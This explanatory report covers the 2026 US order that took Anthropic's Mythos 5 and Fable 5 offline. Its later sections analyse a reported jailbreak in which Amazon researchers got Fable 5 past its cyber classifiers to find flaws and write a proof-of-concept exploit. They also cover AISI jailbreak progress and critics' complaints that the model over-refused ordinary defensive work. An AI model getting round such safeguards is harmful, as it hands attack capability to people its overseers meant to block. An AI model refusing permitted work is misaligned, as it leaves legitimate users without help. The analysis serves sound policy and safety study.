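# The June 2026 US order that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline

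## The two models and Anthropic's standing with the government

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to share them with foreign persons. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation from outside the US. The requirement covered people living in the US, including some of Anthropic's own employees, according to a company statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.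 Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days. Two weeks later, the department sent a second letter that let named organisations use Mythos 5 again.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and said it would not put it on general sale. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. It could read a program, find a flaw, and write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering.

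In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, it combined several small flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had already patched the flaws in these three examples. The total of "thousands" is Anthropic's own count, and outsiders could not check most of it in April because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

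Anthropic held the model back because the skills used to repair a system can also be used to break into it. It expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach similar capabilities before long, and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The programme gave vetted organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Which organisations should have access later became a separate dispute.

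The independent developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), took the restriction at face value and thought it necessary, even though a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell invites some suspicion that it is advertising. Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

### One model under two names

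Nine weeks later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough. On June 9 it launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved organisations only. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), states that the two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

Separate AI systems called classifiers screen what users send to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competing model), Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they caught some harmless requests and most questions about biology and chemistry. Even so, according to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions ran without a switch.

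Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic said it was deploying the model "in collaboration with the US government" and would consult the government as it widened access. Anthropic also planned a separate programme to give biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones in place.

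Anthropic reported in its technical documentation that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, which partners had had since April. Fable 5, with its classifiers working, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The underlying capability had therefore increased little since April. The change on June 9 was that anyone could now buy access to a model with that capability, with classifiers filtering its use.

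A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore mattered more than a jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's launch post defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or other tool that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only in limited circumstances or takes fresh effort for each task. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect give the user Mythos 5, while a narrow one might provide little that a weaker model could not.

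Anthropic called complete prevention of universal jailbreaks "likely impossible", although its outside testers had not produced one by launch. It said it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

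Anthropic launched both models while it was suing the government. The dispute was with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, over what the military could do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the facts as undisputed when it ruled on the case in August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

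Relations were good until late 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn, the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

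In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each. His argument about weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved was mainly that present AI systems are not reliable enough, though he said such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a rule allowing "all lawful uses" would not protect against this.

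At a meeting on February 24, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second implied Claude was indispensable.

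On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that reached the company on March 4 was much narrower. As Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it applied only to the use of Claude in work for the department, so contractors could still do other business with Anthropic. In 2010 Congress created the power to make such designations, to keep out suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. By Amodei's account, no administration had used the label on an American company before.

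Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, the district court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The government appealed, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal. The appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation and heard argument on May 19, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider in the first week of June, as Miller reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

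When the June 12 letter arrived, a court order protected Anthropic from the government-wide cutoff, but the company was still excluded from the Department of War's supply chain, with a ruling pending. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were trying to obtain its best model, a combination Axios called "an awkward needle to thread" in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it.

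The courts have since reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished it for publicly criticising official policy. The court noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department's negotiator had emailed "we are very close here" the day after the designation. On September 25 the Washington appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with one judge dissenting. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that it had good reason to doubt Claude would perform when needed, since built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

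Some of that gap comes from the wording of the statutes. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person", which fits a domestic supplier far more easily. But the two rulings conflict on whether the government was retaliating for speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

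### The executive order of June 2

A week before the launch, Trump signed the administration's first real policy on models like Mythos. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS News, 2026) reported that he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could make the US lose its technological edge. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed text with the rejected May draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30.

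The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of AI models' cyberattack capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests include a threshold, and the director of the NSA labels any model above it a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

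The text places the government's access before a model's release to "other trusted partners" and sets no waiting time before the model goes on sale to the public. However, PBS News and the law firm King & Spalding both described the 30 days as a period before public release. The sequence in the text resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first.

The order did not require Anthropic to hold Fable 5 back. The framework was not due until the start of August, and participation would be voluntary even then. In a June 10 essay that Just Security quotes, Amodei called instead for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" of the most serious risks, including cyberattacks.

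The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing new AI models. That sentence limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority other laws already give to a department. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls. The bureau's powers on June 12 were therefore the same as before Trump signed the order.

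## Earlier objections to who could use Mythos

Six weeks before the June 12 letter, the White House was trying to limit how many organisations could use Mythos. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (The Star, 2026) cites an April 29 Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 120 companies. About 50 organisations had access then, so the plan would have added about 70.

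### The plan for 120 organisations

Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The fear of misuse had a recent basis, because a small group of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission in April, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. It was unclear how they got in, but limiting access to a short list of customers had evidently not kept other people out.

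Officials worried about capacity because the government itself used the model. The NSA was running Mythos, and each new organisation would compete with it for Anthropic's computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that some officials, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

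In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that compute was a constraint and said the company was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in".

According to reports from that week, officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with the plan. The reports mention no legal order or threat of export controls. The White House was also drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation and use Anthropic's models, including Mythos. It wanted to expand the government's own access while limiting everyone else's. That position is coherent if the model is as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, but it is awkward to put to a private company.

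### The access list

Within five weeks Anthropic announced an expansion more than twice as large. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic had chosen organisations whose code, if successfully attacked, could cause catastrophic harm, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

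Anthropic wanted to widen access quickly because it expected many other AI companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. If Anthropic is right, limiting access to a short list of organisations leaves most defenders unprepared. Officials were concerned that each organisation added to the list would be one more place where someone could misuse the model.

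Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Two anonymous White House officials later gave a less friendly account to the Washington Post, which published it on June 15. Several other outlets have relayed that account, including the Korean broadcaster SBS in Kim's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (2026).

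According to the officials, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations some weeks before Mythos 5 launched, and the administration reviewed and approved it. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more organisations had access. For several days Anthropic did not say who they were, and the administration began to consider export controls. Officials eventually found that Anthropic had given access to a South Korean telecom company they suspected of having ties to China.

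Retellings of the Post's story differ on whether the extra 50 organisations already had access to Mythos, which affects who was at fault. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* quotes the Post as saying they "had already received access", while Herrera and Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *The week that changed AI*, write only that Anthropic had expanded the list. Anthropic's announcement said that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. If the 50 already had access when officials heard of them, the government could object only after the fact.

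Accounts also differ on where the telecom company appeared. Herrera and Nolan place it among the 50 late additions, as does The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Gyu (2026), in *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model*, puts it on "the list submitted by Anthropic", which could mean the 111. If so, the administration had approved the company before objecting to it. The company was more likely among the late additions, because the specific accounts agree on this and Gyu's wording could fit either list.

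The totals roughly agree only if all 111 approved organisations were new to the programme. Adding another 50 or so then gives about 160 new organisations, which Anthropic could fairly have rounded to 150. With the original 50, the total is slightly more than the figure of about 200 in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If the 111 included the original partners, there would be only about 110 new organisations, far short of Anthropic's figure. The 120 in the April plan included the original partners, so it cannot be the same list as the 111. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders cannot check any of this.

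The simplest reading is that the White House had changed its mind by late May. It opposed adding 70 organisations in April but approved 111 a few weeks later. The complaint about computing capacity does not appear in any of the later accounts.

### SK Telecom

The Post did not name the telecom company. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reported that Wired had identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom had announced on June 4 that it had joined Project Glasswing and had early access to Mythos, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported that SK Telecom's two main competitors also denied involvement. KT said an internal review had found "no such issues", and LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer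 Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos.

SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying that nobody had confirmed the anonymous claims and that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". That is too sweeping given its past investments there, though its present business in China is tiny. Tom's Hardware found in the company's filings that it earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people. In 2004 it formed a joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, and two years later it put $1 billion into China Unicom bonds that became a stake of about 6.6%. It sold the stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion but still lists an investment of about $17 million in the joint venture.

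None of this shows that the Chinese state controls SK Telecom or that anyone in China used Mythos through the company. Tom's Hardware suggests that the concern was really about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But the chipmaker SK hynix, also part of SK Group, received Mythos access in the same expansion, and none of the accounts mentions an objection to it. Either officials had specific information about SK Telecom that they have not made public, or they applied their concern unevenly.

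People on both sides agree that Anthropic removed the company. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked it to cut off a "global telecommunications company" and that it did so quickly. Wired reported that Anthropic complied immediately, days before the June 12 letter. Even in the Post's account, as Kim relays it, a source said that Anthropic acted promptly. Anthropic still named SK Telecom among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on June 17 and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry.

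Officials also complained that Anthropic kept them waiting for the names. None of these accounts includes a response from Anthropic to that complaint. The delay may have done more damage than the choice of carrier, because a government that relies on a company's voluntary disclosures has little else to go on when they arrive late.

### Talk of export controls before Fable 5

The sources conflict on whether Anthropic knew that export controls were possible. The White House told Axios that it had threatened the company with them a couple of weeks before the June 12 letter, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In the same article, *They screwed us*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked a telecom company's access without any such threat. Wired also reported that officials made no threat at that stage.

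The Post's and Wired's accounts can both be true, because officials may have discussed controls for weeks without telling Anthropic. Only the White House's claim that it made a threat directly contradicts the company's account. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable a national security threat. That statement doesn't cover the earlier dispute, which was about Mythos Preview.

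All these accounts date from after June 12. By then officials had an interest in showing that they had not acted on a day's notice, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had received no warning. The Post's story also shifts some responsibility away from Amazon, whose chief executive had told the government on June 11 about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. His ownership is a reason to treat the story with care, but the White House told Axios much the same thing, so it is not a reason to dismiss it. Gizmodo goes too far in concluding that the directive was "already locked and loaded", because the officials said they had been considering controls, not that they had them ready.

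Herrera and Nolan, again relaying the Post, write that the NSA was "actively pushing" the administration to impose emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The Korean retellings and Gizmodo leave this out, so the only source is a secondhand account of one newspaper's reporting, with no details of what the NSA proposed or when. If the claim is right, the pressure came from an agency that used Mythos and knew it well, and whose director would decide which models the June 2 executive order covered.

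Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems when Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested it together, according to an official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* quotes a stronger claim from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who said at a congressional hearing that the NSA's chief, Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

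Warner was repeating someone else's account, and finding a vulnerability is not the same as breaking in. The agencies took part in the test, so it isn't evidence of misuse either. The test makes the NSA's reported alarm easier to understand, although neither news story connects it with a push for export controls.

The earlier dispute may also help explain why the June 12 letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Doubts about the access list are a much stronger reason to restrict Mythos 5 than Amazon's finding about Fable 5, because approved organisations used Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards anyway. Any distrust of the list for Mythos Preview would have applied to Mythos 5 too, since the same organisations could move to the newer model. But officials may have covered both models simply because they are the same model underneath.

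### The report of Chinese access

On June 13, two days before the Post's story, the news site Semafor published a more serious allegation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It reported that the White House had imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The article cited one unnamed "person familiar with the matter" and offered no evidence for the suspicion. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation had accessed the model, how it had done so, or how the White House had found out.

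If the suspicion were correct, the danger would go beyond a few cyberattacks, because a Chinese developer with access to Mythos could try to copy its abilities through distillation. The White House and Sacks did not immediately respond to Semafor. Albergotti reports that Sacks's public explanation of the controls that day was about the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The company prohibits use of its products from within China. It did not say whether officials had raised a China-linked customer before those conversations, and a source close to Anthropic has since acknowledged that the government did ask it to cut off a telecom company.

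Semafor's story is probably an early, vague version of the SK Telecom case, as Gizmodo believes. Both stories involve Mythos, a suspected link to China and a White House that was angry about it, and Axios' account of an entity tied to the Communist Party also concerns a telecom company. The main difficulty is that Semafor described a "group" that gained access by unknown means, which sounds like an intruder, whereas Anthropic had knowingly given SK Telecom access. The forum users who got into Mythos in April were intruders, but none of these reports links them to China.

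A source with partial knowledge could easily have described an approved customer as a group that had "accessed" the model. Officials may also have suspected a separate intrusion that they have never described publicly. Until someone names the group or produces evidence, Semafor's report should not count as a second, independent case of Chinese access. Even in the SK Telecom case, officials alleged only that a customer had ties to China, a much weaker claim than that China had used the model.

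## The Amazon report and how serious the jailbreak was

The danger officials described in public was a jailbreak of Fable 5. On June 11, two days after the launch, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic published this account on June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

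Amazon has said little about its report. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). It is unclear whether anyone asked Amazon to test the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from Fable 5's withdrawal. This makes the report more credible but doesn't show how severe the problem was.

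The two sides are very far apart on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks wrote that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow, involved minor known flaws, and showed nothing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could not do. Some of this disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. A real bypass can unlock very little, or something forbidden that any other model would provide anyway, and even a harmless demonstration can be a warning that someone will find a worse bypass.

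### Fable 5's safeguards and tests

Anthropic used several layers of protection, expecting each to fail sometimes. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, ran classifiers during conversations, and analysed stored traffic afterwards for signs of misuse. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. The 30-day retention rule exists to allow the analysis of stored traffic. The rule also covers people who reach the models through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic said it would not train Claude on the data, according to the trade site VKTR.

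After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not catch. Many security skills are "dual use" (attackers and defenders both need them), so the list has two categories between forbidden and harmless.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
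| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

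Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin", and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls recalled that the model's refusals had been "a source of humor" on launch day. A wide margin makes a slight bypass of the classifiers less serious, because it only gives access to work that Anthropic considered low-risk.

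Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to break the safeguards, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. The testing took thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It included a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for the problems they report) that ran for more than 1,000 hours, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro.

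The British institute made some progress towards one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the technical document Anthropic published with Fable 5 reports that the institute developed a jailbreak within hours. At first it worked only in single-exchange conversations, but within days the institute had extended it to tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps.

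Both statements can be true. CNAS distinguishes how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on from how long a task it keeps working through, and the institute's technique may have kept working through long tasks but worked on only a few kinds of request. CNAS uses the word "universal" for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that the same institute found within six hours in April, but not for the Fable 5 jailbreak. Still, a specialist team had made quick progress against the safeguards, and Anthropic did not mention this in its June 12 statement, saying only that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

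### Whether there was a bypass

On June 12 Anthropic wrote of a "potential" jailbreak for which the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had seen a written report that it believed was behind the order, but it was not certain. By June 30 it was describing Amazon's technique as a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so Anthropic and the government now agree that a bypass exists.

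Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, does dispute it. Anthropic privately gave her a copy of the research and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that this "is not a guardrail bypass". But by her own account Fable 5 refused at first and helped later, and most people use "bypass" to mean getting a model to help after its safeguards have made it refuse. Her objection is really that the model should not have refused.

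Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, and spent years helping to renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic did choose her, and she had already fought to keep export controls away from defensive security work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration has cast her as a "radical Democrat", but that label has no bearing on her reading of the research. She believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert who had seen the paper, so much of the public argument depends on her description of it.

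The government's main technical support is an NSA check of Amazon's findings. A senior White House official said the agency had verified them, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered, which was relaying a Politico story. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the same Politico reporting when it says officials felt they had "proof". If the NSA reproduced the technique, it confirmed that the bypass worked, but that alone would not show how useful the bypass was to an attacker.

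There may have been more than one finding. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood on June 12 that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials, though they may have been passing on the same concern. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also announced a jailbreak soon after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. The public argument about severity has focused almost entirely on Amazon's report.

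### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only that the technique had found flaws. Four days later, several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred instead on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Anthropic acknowledged one such demonstration in its June 30 account.

Moussouris describes the output as scripts for testing whether a fix works. She and Amazon's researchers may well be describing the same code, because the obvious way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. Defenders write such code every day, and an attacker could use it as a starting point.

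This demonstration is the part of Amazon's finding that Anthropic has most trouble explaining away. Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk and states that it blocks their automatic generation. Yet it rates every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, and it describes what Amazon's technique gave access to as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Two reasonable points count in Anthropic's favour. Moussouris says that the researchers had to do several steps by hand, so the model was not generating exploits automatically, and Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Even so, the safeguards let through something close to the automatic exploit generation they were supposed to stop.

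It was also far from a cyber weapon. An attacker with a proof of concept still has to find and reach a target running the unpatched software. They usually also need more code to take control of the machine, avoid detection and steal or destroy something. Most of that further work is in Anthropic's prohibited category, and no account of Amazon's report mentions Fable 5 doing it.

Sacks may have meant that the model itself was the weapon and that the jailbreak made it usable. Axios' sources similarly said that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threaten national security. On this reading, the phrase describes what Mythos can do unrestrained, and Amazon's results do not show Fable 5 in that state. Sacks was also relaying what others had told him. Tom's Hardware quotes him introducing his account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government.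 IAPP reports that he wrote in the same account that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", which fits a narrow gap in the safeguards better than a general collapse.

*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has the most accurate short description. It says the jailbreak reportedly drew out dual-use cyber capabilities that Fable 5 is not supposed to provide.

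Anthropic was right that the flaws found in Amazon's test were known and minor, but the choice of test made that outcome likely. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, so a model that did well would mostly find flaws that somebody already knew about. The results are weak evidence of how Fable 5 would have performed, with the same bypass, on code containing hard flaws that nobody had found, which is where the Mythos models are strongest.

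Albergotti reported in Semafor that a Chinese-linked group had accessed Mythos and that it was unclear how. Nolan, citing Semafor, wrote that the government suspected the group of using the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, which goes further than Albergotti's article. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had told it of any jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

### Whether it added anything beyond other models

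Anthropic's case depends most on its comparison with other models. On June 12 it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. On June 30 it said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the less capable models that could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also said that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from its line of small, cheap models. An attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for code that Haiku can write.

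Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly needed a particular result, but Amazon and the government both have the report and can easily check the claim. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The open letter he organised makes the same argument, but its many signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Moussouris writes that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper.

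Officials have not publicly given a model-by-model rebuttal of Anthropic's comparison. One told Axios that rival models do not worry the administration in the same way, because none exceeds the level Mythos reached. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the official was comparing everything the models can do, while Anthropic compared what they did on the examples in Amazon's report. An unrestrained Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.5. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts.

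Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that would make this comparison decisive. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

A finding that scores zero on the first of these scores zero overall, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

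If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would also score zero, or very close to it, but much higher on ease. Axios reports that Anthropic officials told the administration the technique was relatively simple, and Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy. Anthropic meant the simplicity to be reassuring, but an official who assumed that the technique unlocked Mythos would have found it alarming. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so the scale is not a neutral measure of this case, although Amazon is one of the companies working on it.

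### Whether a narrow bypass predicts a broad one

The government's best argument is that if one team could get past the safeguards within two days, a hostile government with more time and people might get much further. This argument does not depend on Amazon's results being dangerous in themselves. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

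Anthropic responds that narrow jailbreaks usually achieve little and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, so recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases. There is some evidence that defences can stop broad jailbreaks without stopping narrow ones. According to CNAS, an earlier version of Anthropic's defences withstood universal jailbreaks in January 2026 through more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, though testers still found narrow ones.

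According to Anthropic, the safety margin means that a minor jailbreak gets a request past the edge of what the classifiers block, while more harmful requests remain blocked. This depends on a technique that succeeds with a mild request failing with a more harmful one. Some techniques would fail because the more harmful request is easier to recognise, but others might still succeed, especially if they make a request look more innocent than it is. Testing this requires trying the technique on progressively more dangerous tasks. Anthropic states that Amazon's technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes compare models on the flaws in Amazon's report and do not show whether the technique would work on more dangerous tasks.

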